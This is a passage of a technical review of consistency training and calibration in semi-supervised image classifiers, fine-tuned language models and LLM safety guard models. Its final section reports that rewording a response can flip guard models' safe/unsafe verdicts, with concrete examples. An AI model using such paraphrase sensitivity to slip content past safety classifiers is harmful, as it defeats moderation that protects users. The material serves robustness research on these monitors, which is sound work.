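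The derivation requires hard labels, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that it does not entirely hold for soft ones. UDA's sharpened targets are close to hard labels, however. With two classes and τ = 0.4, a prediction of 0.80 gives a target of 0.97. If the augmented copy's prediction is also 0.80, the push is 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a hard label and zero for an unsharpened target. At 0.90, the sharpened target gives 96% of the push of a hard label. So when the two copies agree, sharpening would have at least 85% of the effect of a hard label for every prediction that passes the CIFAR-10 mask.

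### ECE on images

All the following measurements are on clean images, and most are of methods with hard labels, so they provide indirect evidence about UDA on text and none about corrupted inputs. Loh, Dangovski and colleagues did include UDA in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), where they trained Wide ResNets and computed ECE with ten bins.

| Data and number of labels | UDA accuracy (%) | UDA ECE (%) | FixMatch accuracy (%) | FixMatch ECE (%) |
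|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 94.3 | 5.0 | 94.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 95.7 | 3.9 | 95.7 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 56.4 | 36.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 72.9 | 18.5 | 74.2 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 77.3 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 14.7 |

If nearly all the miscalibration is overconfidence, UDA's average confidence can be estimated as accuracy plus ECE. This estimate is between 91% and 100% in every row, while accuracy ranges from 44% to 96%. The network with 400 labels was wrong more than half the time, with an estimated average confidence of about 93%. On CIFAR-10, the ECE is low only because the network makes few errors, and it is still about nine tenths of the error rate.

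UDA and FixMatch have almost the same ECE except where their accuracy differs, which fits the calculation that sharpening at a temperature of 0.4 acts much like a hard label. But Loh and colleagues also varied the temperature directly, and their results complicate this explanation. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, a modified UDA with a Bayesian final layer had an accuracy of 57.9% and an ECE of 34.4% at a temperature of 0.4, compared with 59.2% and 33.4% without sharpening (a temperature of 1.0). By the same estimate, average confidence was about 92% with sharpening and 93% without, so the lower ECE with softer targets came entirely from slightly higher accuracy.

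Sharpening therefore can't be the main cause of overconfidence in that experiment. The most likely remaining cause is the labelled loss. A network can memorize 400 images and push its confidence on them towards 100%, and this high confidence may carry over to other images. An unsharpened consistency term would do little to prevent this, since it only penalizes differences between the predictions for the copies.

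Loh and colleagues also tracked UDA and FixMatch during training with 400 labels. Confidence on the unlabelled images kept rising, while a growing share of the accepted labels was wrong, and test accuracy eventually fell. This process, in which a network reinforces its own mistakes, is known as confirmation bias. Loh and colleagues report each network near its point of best test accuracy, so networks trained for a fixed time would probably have worse results than those in the table.

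Loh and colleagues give no ECE for a network trained on the labelled images alone, so their results don't show whether the unlabelled loss made calibration worse. Mishra and colleagues compared FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch with such a baseline on CIFAR-100 and found all three more accurate but worse calibrated. If the three methods are overconfident at every confidence level, their confidence must have risen by more than their accuracy. With AugMix and DiGN, by contrast, most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy on corrupted images.

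With 200 labels, Mishra and colleagues measured an ECE of 27.8% for FixMatch (31.3% error), 22.0% for FlexMatch (28.3% error) and 18.3% for FreeMatch (23.9% error). FixMatch was thus wrong on almost a third of the images, with an average confidence of roughly 96%. Mishra and colleagues used vision transformers partly because these tend to be well calibrated. The networks started from pretrained weights, as the BERT classifiers do, so overconfidence in semi-supervised learning is not limited to networks trained from scratch.

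MixMatch, another semi-supervised method, was well calibrated in the same comparison although it also sharpens its targets. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to averaging several predictions and using mixup. MixMatch was much less accurate, with an error rate of 37.7% at 200 labels.

### Repairs

Loh and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. To produce a target, the network samples 50 sets of weights for that layer and averages the predictions. The mask then keeps the images on which the 50 predictions vary least, whatever their confidence. This adds 2% to 5% to the training time. They also weakened the sharpening by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.9.

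| Data and number of labels | UDA accuracy (%) | UDA ECE (%) | Bayesian UDA accuracy (%) | Bayesian UDA ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 94.3 | 5.0 | 95.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 72.9 | 18.5 | 75.3 | 16.7 |

With 400 labels, accuracy rose by 15.7 points and ECE fell by 18.1, so confidence fell by only about 2 points. With 4,000 labels, confidence hardly changed. Loh and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better calibration. But the figures are equally consistent with higher accuracy lowering ECE, because the new mask lets fewer wrong labels into training and the network then makes fewer mistakes. An ECE of 31% is still very poor.

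Mishra and colleagues limited the logits instead. Their penalty applies when the top logit exceeds another by more than a margin m, and only on images where both copies have the same top class:

λ · Σ max(0, max_j l_j − l_k − m), summed over the classes k.

The penalty lowered ECE in all 18 settings (three methods on three datasets, each with two numbers of labels) and lowered the error rate in 16 of them. For FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, ECE fell from 27.8% to 21.6% and error from 31.3% to 27.6%. ECE fell by 2.5 points more than error did, so confidence fell slightly too. In the same setting, adding the Bayesian layer to FixMatch gave an ECE of 25.0%. The penalty helped SimMatch, which uses soft targets, only a little, lowering its ECE from 9.6% to 9.2% with 1,000 labels.

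The margin of 10 used on CIFAR-100 is very permissive, because a top logit that leads all 99 others by exactly 10 still gives a confidence of 99.6%. The largest improvement came on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where FreeMatch's ECE with 40 labels fell from 10.5% to 3.7%. Mishra and colleagues had tuned the margin down to 4 for this dataset. With ten classes, that corresponds to a confidence of at most 86%, close to the network's accuracy of 87%. The penalty therefore came close to setting confidence equal to average accuracy, much as a well-chosen temperature would. The result is also uncertain, because the paper gives its standard deviation as 0.9 in one place and 5.6 in another.

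An ablation offers mixed support for the min-entropy argument. If agreement between the copies causes the poor calibration, the penalty should work best when applied only to images whose copies agree. It did for FlexMatch and FreeMatch, whose calibration got worse when the penalty covered all accepted images. But for FixMatch with 200 labels, the wider penalty lowered ECE from 21.6% to 19.3% and error from 27.6% to 25.7%. Mishra and colleagues nonetheless describe the wider penalty as harmful in every case.

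Neither study compares its repair with temperature scaling. Loh and colleagues point out that such corrections usually need held-out labelled data, which is scarce in this setting. The problem is serious for a classifier as accurate as UDA's on IMDb, which has an error rate of 4.2%. It would have a 42% chance of classifying all 20 reviews in a held-out set correctly, in which case the best-fitting temperature would be zero, the useless value that Mattei and Loureiro describe. With 200 held-out reviews the chance falls to about 0.02%, but 200 labels is ten times as many as the classifier needed for training.

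## R-Drop and the calibration of fine-tuned text models

R-Drop passes the same text through the network twice, with different random noise in the hidden units, and uses a KL term to penalize the difference between the two predictions. Unlike UDA, it doesn't depend on altering text without changing its meaning. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *R-Drop* and found that it improved translation, summarization and text classification, but they did not measure calibration. The closest method with published ECE figures hardly changed the calibration of text classifiers, while temperature scaling nearly halved their ECE.

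### Two passes with different dropout masks

The noise comes from dropout, a standard technique that sets a random share of the hidden units to zero at every training step. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Each random choice of units, or mask, produces a slightly different sub-model. R-Drop runs every training example through the network with two masks, which gives two predictions, p_1 and p_2. The loss is

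L = −ln p_1(y) − ln p_2(y) + α · ½ [KL(p_1 ‖ p_2) + KL(p_2 ‖ p_1)],

where y is the right answer. In translation, the network makes one such prediction for every word of the output. Gradients flow through both predictions, so neither is a fixed target. Because the loss adds two cross-entropies instead of averaging them, an α of 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the general consistency loss.

Liang and colleagues set the weight α to 5 for translation, 0.7 for summarization and at most 1 for text classification. In the earlier two-class example, the logits of 3 and 1 now come from two masks instead of two inputs. Halving both logits lowers the total loss only if α is above about 2.5. The network can therefore reduce the loss on this correctly classified example by becoming less confident at the translation weight, but not at the classification weights. Adding 3 to both logits reduces the loss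 at any weight.

The implementation puts each example into the batch twice, so a training step takes about as long as an ordinary step with a doubled batch (10 milliseconds against 9 in a translation experiment). Training also takes longer to converge. Liang and colleagues compared training times on German–English translation, with half as many distinct examples per batch for R-Drop. After 10 minutes, ordinary training had a BLEU score (overlap with reference translations, from 0 to 100) of 27.1 and R-Drop had 16.1. R-Drop was slightly ahead after 90 minutes, at 34.9 against 34.5, and reached 36.4 after 300. Once trained, the network runs as fast as one trained without R-Drop.

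### The gap between training and use

Dropout is normally off at test time. Training minimizes the average loss of the sub-models, but the full network makes the predictions, and its loss may be different. Liang and colleagues argue that agreement between the sub-models narrows this gap. For a linear model, they prove that if the average KL divergence between sub-models is at most ε, the two losses differ by at most c√ε, where c is a constant. The proof has three steps:

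1. The loss can change only in proportion to the logits, so the gap is small if the sub-models' logits stay close to those of the full model.
2. A small KL divergence means that two sub-models give nearly the same probabilities.
3. If their probabilities are close, their logits are close too, up to a factor that depends on how steeply the logits change with the probabilities.

That factor grows with confidence, because the softmax is flat where its output is near 1. With two classes, the factor is 1/(p(1 − p)) at probability p, or 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. As with the earlier penalties, a very confident network can therefore have a low divergence even if its logits are unstable.

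In the proof's linear model, dropout acts directly on the logits, so the sub-models can agree only if the logits are small, which means low confidence. A deep network can also make its sub-models agree by spreading the evidence for an answer over many hidden units, so that losing some of them makes little difference. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, so it can't show which of these happens in practice.

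### Results on language understanding and translation

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on the eight English tasks of the GLUE benchmark. The GLUE score is accuracy for six tasks and a correlation coefficient for the other two.

| Task | Metric | Without R-Drop | With R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, BERT-base | Average score | 82.85 | 84.06 |
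| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | Average score | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| Eight small translation tasks | BLEU | 32.44 | 34.68 |
| English–German, large dataset | BLEU | 29.12 | 30.91 |
| English–French, large dataset | BLEU | 42.69 | 43.95 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 44.16 | 44.51 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text, basic model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 26.62 | 24.94 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text, stronger model | Perplexity | 18.87 | 18.07 |

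Perplexity is the only metric here that depends on the predicted probabilities. It is the exponential of the NLL per word, so the drops in perplexity mean that R-Drop lowered the NLL per word by about 0.07 nats for the basic model and 0.04 for the stronger one. This is evidence of better probabilities on clean text. But NLL also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't show whether calibration improved.

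Most of R-Drop's gain came from the KL term, at least in translation. On German–English, ordinary training reached a BLEU score of 34.64, two passes without the KL term reached 34.93, and full R-Drop reached 37.25. The term accounts for 2.32 of the 2.61 points, or 89%, whereas in the AugMix ablation on CIFAR-10-C it accounted for 12% of the gain in accuracy. The difference makes sense because AugMix adds new kinds of images, while a second dropout mask adds little to ordinary training, which already draws a new mask at every step.

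Too strong a penalty can do harm. On MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy was 84.5% with an α of 0.5, 83.4% with 1 and 82.3% with 1.5, compared with 83.8% without R-Drop. (The main results give 85.5% with R-Drop, which is higher than any value in this test, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.)

Ni, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended R-Drop in *Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models*. Their method, LR-Drop, also penalizes squared differences between the two sub-models' hidden states and attention matrices in every layer. It raised the average GLUE score further, to 84.55 for BERT-base and 90.41 for RoBERTa-large. GLUE scores measure task performance rather than calibration. A short search of preprints found no ECE for a model trained with R-Drop or LR-Drop, though such measurements may exist.

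### Stability under internal noise

R-Drop trains the network to keep its prediction when dropout removes some of its hidden units. Unlike AugMix and DiGN, it leaves the input unchanged, so it could improve robustness to typos or rewording only indirectly, for instance by teaching the network to use several words as evidence instead of one. This is plausible, but a typo changes the hidden units systematically, while dropout removes them at random.

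On clean text, R-Drop raised BERT's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.9 points on the six GLUE tasks scored by accuracy. If confidence stayed the same, overconfidence would fall by exactly that much, and any larger reduction would require lower confidence.

R-Drop could also make Monte Carlo dropout less effective at improving calibration. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time and averages the predictions from several masks. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), averaging ten predictions lowered BERT's ECE by 2.4 to 3.8 points on six classification datasets and changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Averaging lowers confidence because the predictions differ between masks. R-Drop trains the model to give similar predictions under different masks, so averaging should have less effect afterwards.

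Dropout can also affect calibration without a consistency term. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) applies dropout to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, and reports a lower ECE on the GLUE tasks it covers. A calibration study of R-Drop would therefore need a baseline with a well-chosen dropout rate as well as one with α set to zero.

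### The calibration of fine-tuned models without a penalty

Text classifiers are usually fine-tuned from a pretrained model, and they can already be well calibrated after fine-tuning. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases and choosing the best continuation of a passage. They tested each model on data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source.

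| Test data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source) | 91.23 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 78.79 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| Quora questions (same source) | 91.11 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| Twitter paraphrases (shifted) | 86.72 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| SWAG (same source) | 82.45 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 41.68 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

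ECE on familiar data is already about 2%, and temperature scaling brings it below 1%, so a consistency term can improve it little. It could improve calibration more on the shifted Twitter and HellaSWAG data, where a temperature fitted on the original data hardly helps. The shifted data would need a temperature of about 2.8, compared with 1.39 and 1.10 for the original data.

HellaSWAG also shows why stable confidence is not always desirable. The model's accuracy is 41 points lower there than on SWAG. Assuming the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence falls from about 84% to 54%, which leaves it overconfident by 12 points. If its confidence had stayed at 84%, it would be overconfident by more than 42 points.

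Label smoothing did well on HellaSWAG but badly on all three familiar test sets. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) also reports that label smoothing raised the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa on familiar data. But *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that BERT was better calibrated with label smoothing than with ordinary cross-entropy. A regularizer's effect seems to depend a good deal on the task and training set-up, so a gain from a consistency term on one dataset would be weak evidence of a general benefit.

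Fine-tuned models can be poorly calibrated even on familiar data. Kong and colleagues found that BERT classified 87.4% of newsgroup posts correctly with an ECE of 9.5%, while a small convolutional network classified 83.9% correctly with an ECE of 4.0%. Their training sets contained only about 7,000 to 23,000 texts, and they trained for five to ten passes over the data. Such small sets probably make it easier for BERT to memorize the examples and become overconfident.

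### SMART's smoothness penalty

SMART, a fine-tuning method that Jiang, He and colleagues published in 2020, replaces random masks with a deliberate search for instability. A language model represents each word or word piece as a vector, its embedding. SMART looks for the small change to the embeddings that alters the prediction most, and penalizes the symmetric KL divergence between the original and changed predictions:

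penalty = max ½ [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) + KL(p(x + r) ‖ p(x))], over all changes r no larger than ε.

SMART also limits how far the model's predictions can move from one training step to the next. The same search found no ECE for SMART. The nearest substitute is virtual adversarial training (VAT), which has almost the same penalty. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes VAT as using only KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) and treating p(x) as a fixed target. To find r, VAT starts from a tiny random change and uses the gradient to estimate which direction increases the divergence most.

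Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with VAT and compared it with other methods on test data from the same source as the training data. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | BERT | BERT with VAT | BERT with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 9.24 | 9.07 | 4.42 |
| Newsgroups, 20 topics | 11.61 | 11.28 | 8.17 |
| Scientific articles, 100 fields | 6.81 | 7.27 | 3.63 |
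| Scientific articles, 134 fields | 6.74 | 6.76 | 4.43 |
| Yahoo questions, 8 topics | 10.11 | 10.96 | 5.18 |
| Yahoo questions, 10 topics | 10.54 | 7.92 | 4.24 |

VAT lowered the ECE on three datasets and raised it on three. The only sizeable improvement is in the last row, where accuracy rose by just 0.2 points, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence. Temperature scaling was better than VAT on every dataset. Kong and colleagues chose the VAT settings that gave the lowest ECE on held-out data, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

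Kong and colleagues also tested the classifiers on texts from topics or sources outside the training data. None of the classes is correct for these texts, so ECE does not apply. They scored how well low confidence identifies such texts. VAT improved this score on five of six datasets. For the 20-topic newsgroup classifier, with film reviews as the unfamiliar texts, the score rose from 21.7 to 29.6. Temperature scaling raised it to 32.6, and did better than VAT on five of the six datasets.

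Kong and colleagues' own method had a lower ECE than VAT and temperature scaling on all six datasets, with values between 3.0% and 4.4%. One part trains on blends of two examples with blended labels. The other changes the embeddings in the direction that increases the loss most, then trains the model to be uncertain about the result. This is nearly the opposite of a consistency term like VAT, which trains the model to keep its prediction. Yet the size of the change, 0.001, is also one of the three sizes they tried for VAT. It is evidently hard to know in advance how large a change to the embeddings must be before uncertainty is the better response.

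### Consistency with the pretrained model

A KL term can also compare a model with its pre-trained version, as in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023). Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa predicts masked words, and its predictions are fairly well calibrated even when much of the text is masked. When the share of masked words increased from 15% to 50%, its ECE rose from 3.9% to 4.3% on Wikipedia text and from 3.0% to 5.8% on SNLI sentences.

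Fine-tuning damages this ability. After three passes over the Quora question pairs, RoBERTa's average confidence was nearly 100% on Wikipedia text, where judging whether two questions match makes no sense. He and colleagues therefore continued the masked-word task during fine-tuning. One version uses the new task's text, with the hidden words as labels. Another uses Wikipedia text and penalizes the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's masked-word predictions and those of the original model, which serve as fixed targets.

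| Training on Quora pairs | Quora accuracy (%) | Quora ECE (%) | Twitter accuracy (%) | Twitter ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.26 | 2.44 | 86.15 | 10.09 |
| Masked words from Quora, no KL term | 90.42 | 0.57 | 86.67 | 6.49 |
| Masked words from Wikipedia, KL term | 90.50 | 0.91 | 86.50 | 1.27 |

ECE on the Twitter data fell from 10.1% to 1.3%, while accuracy hardly changed. The model therefore became better calibrated by becoming less confident, unlike AugMix networks on corrupted images. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 96% to 88%.

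He and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling in this comparison. Desai and Durrett applied it to the same pair of datasets, and it lowered RoBERTa's ECE on Twitter only from 9.6% to 7.9%, so a single temperature probably could not match this result. But the experiment does not isolate the KL term, because the Wikipedia text may have helped on its own. The results were also weaker on the third task, where the KL version lowered the ECE on HellaSWAG from 8.8% to 5.2% but raised it on SWAG from 1.4% to 1.9%.

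### Calibration in translation

R-Drop's largest gains were in translation, but a higher BLEU score is weak evidence of better calibration. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured both BLEU and calibration for English–German translation, with and without dropout and label smoothing.

| Training | BLEU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.03 | 25.49 |
| Label smoothing | 24.51 | 14.99 |
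| Dropout | 27.52 | 20.75 |
| Both | 27.65 | 14.26 |
| Dropout and graduated label smoothing | 27.76 | 5.07 |

Adding label smoothing to dropout improved BLEU by only 0.13 points but cut ECE by 6.5 points. Graduated label smoothing cut ECE by another 9.2 points, again with almost no change in BLEU. Liang and colleagues used dropout and label smoothing in their translation experiments, both with and without R-Drop. R-Drop raised their English–German BLEU by 1.8 points, but because ECE can change a lot while BLEU barely moves, that gain doesn't show whether calibration improved, worsened or stayed the same.

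Temperature scaling also reduces calibration error in translation. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a single temperature lowered the ECE of five models from 3.3–9.8% to 2.1–3.8% and changed BLEU by at most 0.2 points.

### Small edits that change the right answer

None of these measurements shows how a text classifier behaves when someone misspells or rewords its input. The Twitter and HellaSWAG data contain new texts from a different source, not corrupted copies of familiar ones. The search found no KL-trained text classifier with an ECE measured on typos. The nearest evidence is for guard models, which screen text for harmful content. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that their ECE fell by up to 40% after consistency training on paraphrases.

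Corrupted text is harder to study than corrupted images, partly because text has no equivalent of slight noise. A program can brighten or darken each pixel of a photograph slightly and increase the change gradually. The smallest possible edit to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole character, and even that can reverse the meaning. Changing one letter turns the hotel review "The room is now clean" into "The room is not clean," and nothing in the new sentence indicates a typing error.

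Suppose a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 97% for the original sentence and 5% for the edited one. Both answers are right, yet the symmetric KL divergence is 2.95 nats, a large penalty. The classifier can reduce it only by making its two predictions more alike, so it learns to rely less on the word that decides the answer. If it ends up giving both sentences 97%, it will be confidently wrong about the edited one. Such edits also break the assumption behind UDA's graph argument.

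The changes that SMART and VAT make to embeddings mostly avoid this problem because they are usually too small to turn one word into another. But that limits their value as training for typos. BERT splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, so a single wrong letter can replace one embedding with several different ones. Kong and colleagues tried changes of 0.00001 to 0.001 for VAT, which is probably far less than the distance between the embeddings of two different words, so a model can be stable within that range and still change its answer when a user mistypes a word.

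## Guard models trained to score paraphrases alike

The guard models in this section read a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, then give a probability that the response is safe. Below 0.5, the verdict is "unsafe". In *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, a 2025 workshop paper, Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording a response can change this probability a lot even if the meaning stays the same. In one example from their later study, *Guarding the Meaning*, it drops from 0.98 to 0.61 when "That's a great point" becomes "Boom! That's the truth." In another, replacing "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access" raises it from 0.21 to 0.90, which changes the verdict to safe.

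The later study also trained six guards with a consistency term over sets of paraphrases. Calibration improved for four and worsened for two. For all six, temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than consistency training alone.

Averages can hide this sensitivity. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B gave the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976 over many prompts. But for at least one prompt, this refusal's score differed from a standard refusal's by 0.988.

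### Writing and filtering the paraphrases

The training data consists of responses with machine-written paraphrases. A second language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, judges whether each paraphrase keeps the original's meaning, regardless of style, with instructions to look out for negations. A stricter setting accepts a "yes" only if the judge gives it a high probability. Pinneri and Louizos then select sets of paraphrases partly by how much the guard's scores vary within them.

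They tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, counting pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 as equivalent. Only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent. Requiring a probability of at least 0.95 raised this to 83%, but the judge then accepted only 14.5% of the equivalent pairs. The error rate is probably lower on the guard data, because those paraphrases are meant to keep the original meaning.

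Some doubtful pairs still appear among the study's own examples. One pairs a formal statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions with "They should go back to their own country." Llama Guard originally scored the first 0.50 and the second 0.02. After training, the scores were 0.19 and 0.06. The second sentence is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so there is some reason to score it lower. As with one-letter edits that reverse a sentence's meaning, the penalty discourages a distinction that may be correct.

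### One target for the whole set

For a set of n wordings with safety scores p_1 to p_n, the loss is

L = (1/n) · Σ |p_i − t|,

where t is a target shared by the whole set. This belongs to the same family as the earlier penalties. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. With two classes, "safe" and "unsafe" differ by the same amount, so the distance is exactly |p_i − t|. Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it is symmetric and bounded, with a maximum of 1.

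The loss has no cross-entropy term and uses no labels, so it doesn't rule out a guard that gives every response the same score. Presumably this doesn't happen in practice because training starts from a working guard and changes it little, fitting only a small LoRA adapter in four passes over the data. The target comes from the model's own current scores, as in UDA, but there are no labelled examples to correct them.

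Pinneri and Louizos compare three choices for the target t: the mean of the scores, their median, and a "skew-aware" value that depends on the direction of the scores' skew. Suppose a guard gives five wordings of a harmful response the invented scores 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. It is right about three and wrong about two.

The mean is 0.52. If training succeeded completely, all five wordings would score 0.52 and the guard would call them all safe. The verdicts would then agree, but three that had been right would be wrong. The median is 0.35, which would make all five verdicts right. But the median follows the majority, so it would be above 0.5 if the guard had called three of the five wordings safe.

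The skew-aware target is meant to be conservative, so that a few high scores don't pull a whole set towards "safe". The study cites the statistician Arthur Bowley, whose coefficient measures skew from the quartiles:

(Q1 + Q3 − 2 · Q2) / (Q3 − Q1).

Here the quartiles are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.90, and the coefficient is 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. The positive sign means the scores have a long tail on the "safe" side. If we take the lower quartile as a simple conservative choice for such a set, the target is 0.25.

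| Target | Value | Loss before training | Verdict if every score reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.324 | Safe |
| Median | 0.35 | 0.290 | Unsafe |
| Lower quartile, as a conservative choice | 0.25 | 0.310 | Unsafe |

Unlike KL divergence, the absolute difference has a small gradient when a score is near 0 or 1, even if the score is far from the target. With the target held fixed, the gradient with respect to the logit of a score p has magnitude p(1 − p). For the wording at 0.95 and a target of 0.25, this is about 0.05, compared with 0.70 for KL. This loss therefore has the most difficulty correcting the guard when it passes a harmful paraphrase with near certainty.

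### Label flips and accuracy

The label flip rate measures how often the safety scores of a response and its paraphrases fall on opposite sides of 0.5. *Guarding the Meaning* reports this rate separately for three score ranges: below 0.25 (confidently unsafe), 0.25 to 0.75 (ambiguous) and above 0.75 (confidently safe). Averaged over the three ranges and six models, skew-aware training lowered the rate from 36.1% to 14.9%, consistent with the study's headline figure of about 58% less variability.

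This average is a poor measure of how many verdicts flip. Temperature scaling never changes a verdict, yet it lowered the average to 21.1%. For the smaller ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, the average fell from 35.0% to 1.0%. These drops occur because the scaled scores fall into different ranges. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge this and also report the rate on each side of 0.5, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged.

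On that measure, training still helped, but less evenly. Among responses the guard called unsafe, the flip rate fell for all six models. It fell from 79.5% to 36.8% for the smaller Llama Guard and from 59.1% to 50.0% for the larger one. Among responses the guard called safe, the rate rose for five of the six models, though from a low level. The largest rise was from 0.8% to 3.6%, for the smaller ShieldGemma. If the guard calls most responses safe, small rises among them can offset a good part of the larger falls among the unsafe ones.

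The mean target often gave the fewest flips, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, as in the worked example. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of questions and answers with human safety labels, the average F1 score fell from 71.6% to 71.2% with the mean target and to 71.1% with the median. With the skew-aware target it rose to 71.9%.

Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for all six models with the skew-aware target. In the appendix, the gains range from 0.4 to 3.2 points and average 1.7 points, which is a relative gain of 2.6%. The study's headline gain of about 2.5% therefore appears to be relative.

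### Unseen styles

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the skew-aware models on paraphrases in styles not used in training, such as pirate talk and mock-archaic English. The table gives flip rates in percent before and after training. Granite Guardian, the third model family, is from IBM.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 84.9 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
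| Llama Guard 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |

Both ShieldGemma models improved in all three ranges. The larger Granite Guardian got worse in two of them, and its flip rate among confidently safe responses rose from 18.90% to 26.85%. Both Llama Guards also flipped more often on confidently safe responses.

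The rates for confidently unsafe responses probably come from very little data, although they look the most impressive. All twelve match simple fractions with denominators of 33 or less, such as 7/12, 3/11 and 1/4, which would be unlikely if the test had contained hundreds of such responses. Each model's own scores also determine which responses fall in each range, so the "before" and "after" figures may cover different responses.

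### Calibration model by model

Guard models could be much better calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.4% on responses, and several gave most of their answers with confidence above 90%.

Pinneri and Louizos measured ECE on BeaverTails, using the labelled answers in their original wording. They did not report ECE for paraphrases, although each paraphrase could have kept its original's label, so their calibration results cover only clean inputs. The next table compares temperature scaling, skew-aware consistency training and the two together. All figures are percentages.

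| Guard | Accuracy before → after training | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, training | ECE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 68.4 → 71.6 | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 8B | 72.5 → 74.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 80.1 → 80.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 81.2 → 83.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8 → 49.0 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
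| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6 → 48.6 | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

Training reduced the ECE of the two Llama Guards by 35% and 29%, so the "up to 40%" in the study's abstract is somewhat more than its tables support. The ShieldGemma models' ECE fell by about a tenth. Calibration got worse in both Granite Guardians, and the smaller one's ECE nearly doubled, although the study describes their calibration as maintained.

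Training made all six guards less confident relative to their accuracy, which explains the whole pattern. The smaller Llama Guard's accuracy rose by 3 points. If it is overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 97% to 90%, and this drop accounts for roughly 70% of its improvement in ECE. The same holds for the larger Llama Guard. The Granite Guardians had little overconfidence before training. Their best-fitting temperatures fell from 1.13 to 0.75 and from 0.96 to 0.57, so both were underconfident afterward.

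One would expect this loss to lower confidence. A target that summarizes conflicting scores is usually less extreme than the most extreme of them, and the training has no sharpening or labelled loss to push confidence back up. UDA has both, and its networks were very confident.

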